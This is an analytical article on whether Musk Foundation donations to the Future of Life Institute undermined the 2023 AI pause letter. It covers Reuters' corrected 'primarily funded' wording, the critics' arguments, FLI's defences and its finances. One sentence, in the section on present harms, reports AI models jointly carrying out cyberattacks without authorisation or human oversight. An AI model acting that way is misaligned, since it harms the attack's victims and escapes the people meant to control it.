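# Musk Foundation funding of the Future of Life Institute and the credibility of the 2023 AI pause letter

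## The letter, its publisher and what Reuters reported

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on large-scale risks from technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter, and his private charity, the Musk Foundation, which is legally separate from his companies, had given FLI money. On 29 March the Reuters news agency reported that FLI was funded primarily by the foundation, and it repeated the word "primarily" in a second story two days later. Reuters soon corrected the second story to call the foundation a "major" donor. By then other outlets had printed the original wording, and critics were asking whose interests the letter served.

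### The institute and the letter

Five people founded FLI in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its president when the letter came out, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was its executive director. The other founders were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI lab DeepMind. FLI pays for research, holds conferences and lobbies governments. Its concerns include AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

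The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. For governance, the letter called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, auditing, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

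FLI made much of its case through questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away even fulfilling jobs, or build minds that might one day replace them. It wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", though several technology executives signed the letter. FLI also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

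The journalist Kahn (2023) pointed out in Fortune on the day the news broke, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign…*, that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run. On any measure, the limit was just above GPT-4, OpenAI's newest product, so a pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a stronger model, while developers further behind could have gone on training up to GPT-4's level.

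The letter is dated 22 March, but the press began covering it only a week later. FLI had shared it under embargo, and someone posted it on social media before the planned release. Pranksters then added false signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also appeared, and OpenAI had to deny that he had signed. FLI tightened its checks. The false names, which had nothing to do with funding, hurt the letter's credibility in its first days. The letter still had substantial genuine support, with more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March and 27,565 signatures by FLI's count on 5 May.

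### Musk's ties to FLI and to OpenAI

Musk was near the top of the list of prominent signatories, below the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, he paid for the institute's first grant programme, for academic research on AI safety, shortly after it was founded, and the Musk Foundation gave money later.

Musk's history with OpenAI made these ties more contentious. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and co-chaired it with Altman, and Kahn describes him as its biggest initial donor. He left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year and went on to take billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Musk became a loud critic. A Bloomberg story that Carrier Management (2023) reprinted on 29 March quotes him calling OpenAI a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".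 The same story mentioned a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Musk was looking into starting a rival lab. He started one, xAI, that year.

From the first day, news readers could see that the letter would have held OpenAI at GPT-4, and that Musk, a signatory and donor, had fallen out with OpenAI and might soon compete with it. Bloomberg's reporters connected the two, writing that the call for a pause highlighted the tensions between Musk and OpenAI. The record also supports a more charitable reading of Musk's motives, since he had been warning about AI and paying for research on its safety before OpenAI existed. What the reporters wrote about FLI's funding could influence which reading people accepted.

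### An earlier label in Politico

Politico had described FLI through its connection to Musk before Reuters did, in a story about FLI's lobbying in Brussels. FLI had opened an office there in mid-2021, as the European Union (EU) began debating its AI Act. The story came out while Musk, Twitter's new owner, was laying off staff there, so it dates from November 2022 or soon after.

Politico described a lobbying group with Musk's backing and called him its "most prominent patron", according to an English summary on NEWS.am, an Armenian news site. Politico also named Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as backers. The summary does not rank the three by amount, so Musk may not have been the largest donor. The story's concern was that Musk's conduct at Twitter might make lawmakers nervous about talking to FLI. The summary did not suggest that FLI was working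 for Musk's businesses. Politico reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of FLI's arguments over the AI Act. It also quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, who found FLI's people pragmatic and competent, if sometimes too worried about technology.

### The first Reuters story and the EU register

Reuters published *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* on 29 March 2023. The article mostly describes the letter and the first reactions to it, with one paragraph on FLI's funding. Citing the EU Transparency Register, Reuters reported that FLI was "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation" and named two other funders. One was Founders Pledge, a London group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. The other was Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity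 that distributes money on behalf of its donors.

The sentence could mean either that the Musk Foundation supplied most of FLI's money and the other two supplied some of the rest, or that the three together were the main funders, which is a much weaker claim about Musk.

Reuters cited "the European Union's transparency register", a public list of organisations that lobby the EU's institutions. Each organisation fills in its own entry, including where its funding comes from, and FLI's finances page refers readers to "our entry" for this information. Reuters was therefore relying on FLI's own declaration, though readers might assume that EU officials had looked into FLI's accounts. In one way this strengthens the report, since FLI could hardly deny a donation it had declared itself. But the word "primarily" depends on which donations the entry covered.

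Each register entry covers a particular financial year, so its contents change. When InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile drew on the register in May 2024, FLI was declaring its income for 2023, nearly all of it from one individual. The entry that journalists consulted in March 2023 seems to have covered 2021. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is…*, written within days of the second Reuters story, gives an exact figure for that year, about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation. It calls the foundation FLI's "largest listed donor". This wording is more careful than "primarily funded" because it allows for unlisted donors, and FLI names Buterin as its largest donor by far.

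Bloomberg made much the same claim as Reuters on the same day, 29 March. Its reporters wrote, in the version on Carrier Management, that FLI counted the Musk Foundation as its "biggest contributor", but they gave no source. The agreement between the two agencies is limited confirmation, because both may have relied on the same register entry.

### The second story and its correction

Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* on 31 March. It was by Martin Coulter, who had also worked on the first story, and mainly covered the anger of four researchers whose work FLI had cited in the letter. The article mentioned the funding in passing. Aaj TV's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), which the Pakistani broadcaster posted on 1 April, preserves the original wording. It describes FLI as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation"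 in a sentence about critics who accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present harms.

Two days later, Coulter no longer mentioned the register, so readers could not tell that the claim rested on a self-declared list. Coulter also omitted Founders Pledge and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That removed the ambiguity and left only the stronger reading, which Reuters now stated as fact.

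Reuters then corrected the story, adding a note at the top that "the Musk Foundation is a major, not the primary donor to FLI" but giving no reason for the change. The sixth paragraph now says in a short, separate sentence that the foundation is a major donor. The financial site FX Empire carries the corrected version, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Coulter, 2023), with a time stamp of 5 April 2023. That time stamp and Aaj TV's copy suggest that Reuters made the change between 1 and 5 April.

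The headline kept "Musk-backed", which is defensible because Musk had signed the letter and so backed the campaign in the ordinary sense. But a reader who went on to the paragraph about the Musk Foundation's donations could easily conclude that Musk had paid for the campaign, which Coulter did not report. He reported that the foundation gave money to FLI and, lower in the same story, included Tegmark's statement that Musk played no part in drafting the letter.

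Whether Reuters ever corrected its 29 March story is less certain. The copy on Kitco, a precious-metals site, has "primarily funded" and no correction. The same words appear in the Utah news site KSL.com's archived copy, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, and in the Indian site ThePrint's copy, which is credited to Narayan, Hu and colleagues and was still unchanged in April 2026. These copies suggest that Reuters made no correction, but they can't settle the matter, since websites often don't update the agency stories they reprint. If Reuters didn't correct the story, that may be because its reporters had attributed the claim and named the other funders, which made it easier to defend.

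### How the first wording spread

The correction to the second story did not reach every outlet that ran the story. FX Empire carried it, but Aaj TV and BusinessWorld, a newspaper in the Philippines, did not. BusinessWorld ran a fuller version that included a published reply to FLI from Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written one of the papers cited in the letter. Reuters had evidently added their reply while "primarily funded" was still in the text, so readers of that version saw the critics' case alongside the overstated funding claim.

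Other outlets repeated the claim in their own stories, which a Reuters correction would not change. *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes on…*, published by the US conservative outlet The Blaze, cited the EU register in describing FLI as primarily funded by the Musk Foundation, but left out the other two funders. Coulter's story had also dropped those funders, but The Blaze kept the attribution to the register, which gave the claim the apparent authority of the EU.

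More than a year after the letter, InfluenceWatch still listed the Musk Foundation, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge as sources of FLI's money, citing a New York Post story of 29 March 2023 whose headline closely follows the one from Reuters. InfluenceWatch did not repeat Reuters's word "primarily" and wrote only that FLI "has received funding" from them, which is accurate. The next line reports a 2021 gift worth $665.8 million from Buterin, whom the Reuters sentence did not mention.

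## The case that Musk's money compromised the letter

Critics made three charges against the pause letter. Some suspected Musk of trying to hold back OpenAI while he caught up. Others objected that FLI and its backers put distant catastrophes ahead of the harm AI was already doing. Some also thought Musk was a hypocrite for signing a warning about misinformation while he owned Twitter. Hardly any of these critics based their case on FLI's funding. Margaret Mitchell came closest, with one remark to Reuters about FLI's "supporters". Reporters usually made the link to the Musk Foundation, and readers who saw the charges next to a line about it could easily take them for a single charge about money.

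### Holding back OpenAI

The commercial argument was in print by 30 March 2023, a day after the first news stories. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis wrote that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, including many that employed its signatories, time to catch up. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, named two signatories who ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A handful of others said they worked at Google or Microsoft, though Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and stood to lose from a pause. This version of the argument doesn't depend on Musk or on donations to FLI.

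Musk came under suspicion once his own AI plans became public. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* suggests that Twitter had hired two former DeepMind researchers by about the start of March. On 9 March, Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada and was its sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The pause letter is dated 13 days later. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) shows that the press did not find the filing until mid-April.

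Earlier that month, Business Insider had reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models, for a language model at Twitter. The chips probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter had paid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk buys 10000 GPUs for Twitter AI project*. The reports called the purchase recent, so it may have come before or after he signed the letter. Digital Trends reported that some people now wondered whether he had signed to slow everyone else down. Musk announced xAI on 12 July.

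OpenAI made the accusation most forcefully in court, two years after the letter. After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims alleging that he had secretly set up xAI and then, within days, "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have served "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". OpenAI also alleged that in the months before he announced xAI in July 2023, Musk recruited researchers by promising them a rival to OpenAI, and his lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents without mentioning the new company.

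These are a competitor's allegations, and OpenAI was the company that a pause would have restrained most. But the Nevada filing supports the date of incorporation. The secrecy is the most damaging part of the story. News reports in March had mentioned that Musk was looking into a rival lab, but readers of the letter couldn't have known that he had already registered one, so they couldn't discount his signature. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that suit concerned OpenAI's shift away from its original mission, so the verdict doesn't settle why he signed.

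OpenAI's account of the letter attacks Musk but doesn't mention FLI or the foundation's donations. To show that Musk's motives compromised the letter, a critic would have to show that FLI chose its demand to suit him. The only evidence for that in the letter is the cut-off at GPT-4, which has a simpler explanation. Any limit on the most advanced systems restricts whichever company is ahead, and the same demand would have held back Google if Google had been leading. FLI also took the idea partly from OpenAI. The OpenAI statement that FLI quoted suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", meaning the computing power they use to create new models (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

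Musk was also badly placed to use the time. A six-month pause from the end of March would have ended in late September, and Musk had a newly registered company, two researchers at Twitter and perhaps a stock of chips. Google already had large research teams and a chatbot on the market, and would probably have gained much more from a pause at OpenAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI might have lost little.

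Musk told the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record. If he meant it, he can't have been counting on the delay. Many people shared his expectation. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who guessed that the organisers intended the letter as "a conversation starter". Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable".

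Still, Musk made the remark less than four weeks before he announced xAI, when it suited him to play down the pause. A letter can also damage a competitor's reputation without stopping its work, so he could have had a smaller commercial motive even if he didn't believe anyone would pause.

### Musk's conduct after the letter

If Musk signed only to gain time, one might expect him to have lost interest in slowing AI once he had a serious lab of his own. His lab, xAI, grew quickly. By OpenAI's account, it assembled its Colossus supercomputer in three months with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and by spring 2025 it valued itself at $80 billion. Building xAI this way is inconsistent with believing that every lab should stop regardless of what the others do, but compatible with believing that they should all stop together and that stopping alone is pointless.

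Musk did return to the idea of a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve AI models more slowly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk supported Amodei. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

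xAI was behind at the time, which keeps the commercial theory alive. In both 2023 and 2026 he called for a slowdown when he had ground to make up. A competitor looking for an advantage would do this, but so would someone in Musk's position who was sincerely worried. It would be more revealing if he backed a slowdown that cost xAI a lead, or opposed one while xAI was trailing.

Amodei and Altman make the pattern harder to interpret, because they also wanted to slow down and their companies had stronger models than Musk's. A cynic can answer that leading companies want to keep their lead, while those behind want time to catch up. But if everyone who supports a slowdown has a selfish reason to, Musk's reason tells us little about him in particular. His three-word post is also weak evidence of sincerity, since it committed xAI to nothing.

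### Paying for a worldview

The researchers who attacked the letter mostly focused less on Musk's business than on FLI's ideas, especially longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. The main argument for longtermism is that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than a large benefit to people now. Some longtermists expect humans to settle space or live as digital minds, which would make the future population even larger. Someone who reasons this way may consider preventing an AI takeover a higher priority than fixing biased hiring software, even if they think a takeover is unlikely. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Andrew Paul counted Musk among longtermism's champions.

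Donors who hold this view can choose an institute that already agrees with them and pay for its staff, lobbying and publicity without telling it what to write, while researchers with other priorities struggle to be heard. Even if everyone at the institute is sincere, the donors will have changed what journalists and lawmakers pay attention to. This argument is better than the commercial one because it works even if Musk never saw a draft.

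Mitchell came close to making this case in her remarks to Reuters. She said the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities and a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring present harms. Mitchell, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, did not name Musk or explain how the supporters would benefit. By "supporters" she could have meant donors or people who share FLI's outlook. But Coulter had mentioned the Musk Foundation three paragraphs earlier, so readers would naturally have taken Mitchell to mean Musk.

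FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and McMillan-Major about the harms of large language models. Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell in a dispute over the paper. All four responded to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They blame "real and present" harms on the people and companies that deploy AI, and ask regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

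They bluntly traced the hype to FLI's ideology. In a passage that the blogger Per Axbom quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they called FLI a "longtermist organization" and said its letter did not surprise them. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) quotes them calling longtermism "a dangerous ideology". They based their case on FLI's beliefs, so it would be just as strong or weak if FLI had no rich donors. PC Gamer nevertheless mentioned the Musk Foundation's 2021 gift directly before describing their statement.

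Bender and Gebru also made the argument separately, and again relied little on the money. Bender wrote on Twitter that nobody had built a "digital mind" or was building one. She worried about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information. In a later article for Scientific American, she and a co-author accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific research to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. When Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in May 2023, Gebru placed him in this camp, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). She based this on his writing and the people he cited.

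One of Bender's points conflicts with the commercial argument. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported that she thought talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. If so, FLI's letter promoted OpenAI, which probably wouldn't have helped Musk. Different people made the two arguments, so none of them was being inconsistent, but a reader can't simply count both against the letter.

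The worldview argument explains FLI's influence better than its opinions. The founders set up the institute to work on large-scale risks, and Musk gave money to people who were already concerned about them. The letter also doesn't depend on longtermism. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within a few decades has reason to worry about people alive today, without counting future generations. FLI also warned about nearer problems, including propaganda and lost jobs. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the letter as a sign of an emerging conflict between people concerned about AI's existing social effects and people concerned about future risks. The conflict was partly about identity, which may help explain why people who agreed on watermarking ended up on opposite sides.

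The dangers have also become harder to call imaginary. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei cited recent cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out together, without authorisation or human intervention. The attacks were real, even if Bender might reply that the head of an AI company profits from making AI look formidable. But they don't answer the complaint about priorities, because FLI could be right about future dangers and still draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

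### Misinformation and Twitter

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut whose research FLI had also cited, accused Musk of hypocrisy. She told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a letter warning that AI could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", because she thought he was contributing to that problem and making it harder for others to measure. The civil society group Common Cause and others had reported more misinformation on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was also about to start charging for the data that researchers use to study misinformation, which Dori-Hacohen said had already affected her lab.

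Dori-Hacohen disagreed with the letter partly over which route to disaster deserved attention, but she did not simply dismiss existential risk. She had argued in a paper that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI could worsen such dangers without reaching human-level intelligence.

Reporters found a second inconsistency when the Nevada filing showed that Musk had founded an AI company despite calling for a pause. The inconsistency is weaker than it seems, because a new company with no model of its own could have kept within the letter's limit. The complaint about Twitter is harder to answer, but it concerns Musk's conduct as an owner. It would be equally fair if he had never given FLI any money, and it gives no reason to doubt the thousands of other signatories.

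## How the Future of Life Institute defended its independence

FLI responded to the suspicions about Musk on 31 March 2023, two days after Reuters first reported on FLI's funding. Its president, Max Tegmark, spoke to Reuters, and FLI posted a page of questions and answers about the letter. FLI called the page a "live document" that it would keep updating, but none of the ten questions in the current version is about Musk or donors. The rules on donors and conflicts of interest that FLI now publishes date from 2024 or later, so they can't show how it handled them when it wrote the letter.

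### Who wrote the letter

Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, but this left open whether Musk had suggested it or known about it in advance. FLI went further in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts "such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several AI nonprofits. FLI said the other signatories, which would include Musk, took no part and "only found out about the letter when asked to sign".

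A single message in which Musk discussed the letter before FLI asked him to sign would be enough to refute this claim. Dated drafts and accounts from the people FLI consulted would support it, but FLI named only two of those people. Tegmark's statement and the FAQ don't corroborate each other, since both came from FLI.

A lawsuit could reveal such records. In its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. If OpenAI had evidence that Musk was behind the letter, it had every reason to allege this, but its counterclaims, filed some months before that news story, accused him only of supporting a moratorium. This is modest evidence in FLI's favour.

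### Whether the letter was aimed at OpenAI

Tegmark dismissed the claim that Musk was trying to slow down the competition. "It's quite hilarious," he told Reuters, adding, "This is not about one company." Tegmark could speak for FLI's motives but not for Musk's, and Musk did not respond to Reuters.

The wording of the letter supports Tegmark, since FLI addressed it to all AI labs. In practice few companies would have had to stop anything, and FLI acknowledged in the FAQ that its demand concerned "a very small pool of actors". FLI also welcomed a step against OpenAI alone. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission that week to stop new GPT releases, and FLI cited this as a sign of momentum. FLI evidently didn't mind if OpenAI was affected most, but that doesn't mean it was trying to help Musk.

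Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4. If so, he can't have been counting on a delay at OpenAI. But he said this after the pause had failed to happen, and in March FLI had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". The two statements are compatible, because people can hope for things they think unlikely, but the later one is weak evidence of what FLI wanted.

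In September 2025, when Musk had a large stake in an AI company, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. It would apply to xAI as much as to OpenAI, so an institute that served Musk's business interests would have had little reason to campaign for it. The statement doesn't prove what FLI intended in 2023, when xAI had no product, but it is better evidence than anything Tegmark said at the time.

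### Present harms and longtermism

FLI also answered researchers who objected to its priorities. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. In the FAQ, FLI listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms that AI was already causing. It also pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and the US government's framework for managing AI risks. Politico's reporting on FLI's lobbying in Brussels confirms part of that record. Critics could still reply that the letter gave too little space to existing harms.

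Tegmark gave a narrower answer to researchers who were angry that FLI had cited them. A citation, he said, "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not the whole letter. The sentence says extensive research shows that AI can pose profound risks to society and humanity. Most of the cited researchers would probably agree, though they disagree about what the risks are. One of them, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that he stood by the letter. But FLI cited 12 works for that sentence, and a reader could easily have assumed that the cited researchers were alarmed about the same things as FLI.

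In its general *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI now denies that it is affiliated with longtermism or effective altruism. This denial covers formal ties but doesn't rule out shared ideas, which were what the critics objected to. FLI had also taken money from Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group.

### Donors, directors and conflicts of interest

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its five founders make up its board of directors. Musk and Buterin are not on the board, and FLI says that Buterin, its largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions and that his gift was unconditional. The gift agreement would confirm or refute the claim that the gift was unconditional, but informal influence is harder to rule out because a donor can exert it in an unrecorded phone call.

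Tallinn is the exception, since he is both a director and a past donor. FLI has changed how it describes his position, along with some of its other rules. An earlier version of its finances page, with spending figures for 2024, differs from the current one, with figures for 2025:

| Subject | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets FLI's positions | The board and staff teams decide them | Staff teams develop them, and the board makes sure they fit FLI's mission |
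| Tallinn | The one exception to the rule that donors do not influence positions | One of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest |
| Money from AI companies | Refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence | Keeps this rule and names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" |
| Government money | Not mentioned | Refuses it |

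The new wording makes Tallinn's position sound more ordinary but changes little of substance. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still writes that "no other donor" influences its positions, which implies that Tallinn does. It has also shifted the main responsibility for positions from the board to the staff, though its general FAQ still says that the policy team and the board decide them. Tallinn matters for the pause letter because he signed it. If a donor had a say over the letter, he is a more obvious candidate than Musk. FLI credits the text to its staff. Minutes from early 2023 would show whether the directors discussed or approved it.

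FLI adopted its current *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) on 24 February 2024, eleven months after the letter's date. The detailed rules apply to directors, officers, committee members and staff. Anyone who may have a conflict must tell the board, and if they don't, any other director who knows about it should. The person concerned can give the board information, but must then leave the room while the others discuss and vote on whether there is a conflict. If there is, that person must also stay out of the final discussion and vote on the transaction. The remaining directors have to consider whether the transaction is fair, in FLI's interest and the best it could reasonably get. FLI must record all this in its minutes, and the people covered must sign a form each year listing any relevant outside roles.

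These are sensible precautions against insiders who might set their own pay or steer contracts to their own companies, but they do little about donors. A general clause forbids anyone associated with FLI from using their position to further outside interests, but an outside donor has no position at FLI and nothing to declare. If Musk had called Tegmark to propose a letter, the detailed procedures would not have applied unless Tegmark or a colleague had a personal stake. The policy therefore lends little support to the claim that donors don't influence FLI's positions.

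The ban on money from AI companies has a similar gap. It covers SpaceXAI, but Musk could still give in his own name or through the Musk Foundation, and the current rule would not have blocked the foundation's gift in 2021. FLI could close the gap by also refusing gifts from people who control AI companies and from their foundations. Even without that change, it would be awkward for FLI to reject Musk's company by name and then accept money from his foundation. Its endowment probably protects its independence more than either rule does, because FLI can risk annoying donors if it can pay its staff without new donations.

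### The letter's reasons and its signatories

Another defence is that an argument's strength depends on its premises and logic, whoever paid for it, so rejecting FLI's arguments because of Musk's money does not answer them. FLI quoted OpenAI on the possible need for independent review, and anyone can check the quotation. It also claimed that not even the developers of the most powerful AI systems could understand, predict or reliably control them, and researchers can test that claim.

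This defence works for the letter's reasons, but most readers could not assess those reasons. The letter is a few paragraphs long and asserts more than it proves. For readers without technical training, much of its force came from its signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and hundreds of professors. These readers were relying on the signatories' judgment, so it is reasonable to ask whether the signatories were independent. FLI also chose the demand, the timing and whom to consult, and donors paid for the staff who did this.

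People connected to FLI were prominent in the letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy from that month, includes five FLI directors or staff among the first 20 signatories. FLI disclosed these roles beside their names. Musk was third, described as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, with no mention of his donations. Russell was second, and his description omitted his links to FLI. The letter also cites 12 works, including books by Tegmark and Russell.

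Some of Russell's links were financial. In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI then chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and funded them with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI later gave the round's total as $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Open Philanthropy wrote that the aim had been to allocate $6 million of Musk's donation, so most of the money was probably his.

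Futurism named Russell's project among the winners. FLI's grant page, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, lists a recommended $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people want. Russell also sat on FLI's Science Advisory Board in 2016 (Conn, 2016). He was one of the two experts whom FLI named as consultants on the letter, so one of them had been both its adviser and its grantee, and Musk's money probably funded his grant. At least three other grantees from that round signed the letter: Vincent Conitzer, Ramana Kumar and Michael Wellman. There may be more, because FLI held back another $4 million of the Musk-backed programme for later research.

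These grants probably did not buy signatures. FLI awarded them for research, not campaigning, almost eight years before the letter. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Russell's new research centre over $5.5 million, about 16 times the FLI grant. Other grantees apparently felt no obligation to sign. Manuela Veloso, Francesca Rossi and Thomas Dietterich, who had all led major AI research associations, won grants in 2015, but none is among the first 200 names on the copied list.

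According to FLI, the researchers' concern also came before Musk's money. He made his pledge after many of them had signed an earlier FLI letter, in January 2015, calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. "I agree with them," he said. But Open Philanthropy described the 2015 grant round as the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Musk therefore helped build the field that FLI later turned to for advice and support. This fits the critics' argument about worldview much better than the idea that he was trying to hinder OpenAI.

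The letter also had expert support from outside that field. Bengio, the other named consultant, was not a lead researcher on any of the 2015 grants, and neither were John Hopfield and Andrew Barto, two pioneers of machine learning who signed. Bengio wrote that AI had advanced unexpectedly fast and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" (Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*). Because new evidence changed his mind, he is a more persuasive witness than someone who had worked with FLI for years.

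FLI did not hide the grants. Its page on Russell's award is dated 1 February 2023, seven weeks before the letter. But neither the letter nor the FAQ mentioned the award, and the FAQ presented Russell simply as an AI expert. A sentence there about his grant and Musk's donations would have let readers judge how independent the letter's supporters were.

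## What the financial records show

Most US charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that gives their income, spending and assets. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page collects FLI's figures from 2014 to 2024, and Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, which an outside auditor signed in June 2026, cover 2025. ProPublica's figures include total contributions for each year but not the donors' names, so finding Musk's share means comparing them with other records, especially the Musk Foundation's own returns, which list its grants.

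| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Assets at year end | Largest source of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | $13.3 million | $11.1 million | $2.4 million | Possibly Musk |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.2 million | Buterin |
| 2022 | $21,898 | $379.0 million | $11.8 million | No large donor |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.8 million | Probably the Lightcone Foundation |
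| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $6.3 million | Lightcone Foundation |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $5.7 million | Lightcone Foundation |

FLI set up the Lightcone Foundation in 2022 with money that came almost entirely from Buterin.

### What happened to the 2015 pledge

FLI's tax return records only $2.1 million in contributions for 2015, although Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* profile says that in 2015 the foundation donated the full $10 million Musk had pledged. The $2.1 million probably includes a $1,186,000 grant that Open Philanthropy lists for reducing risks from AI. If FLI booked that grant in 2015, Musk and all the other donors together gave about $920,000.

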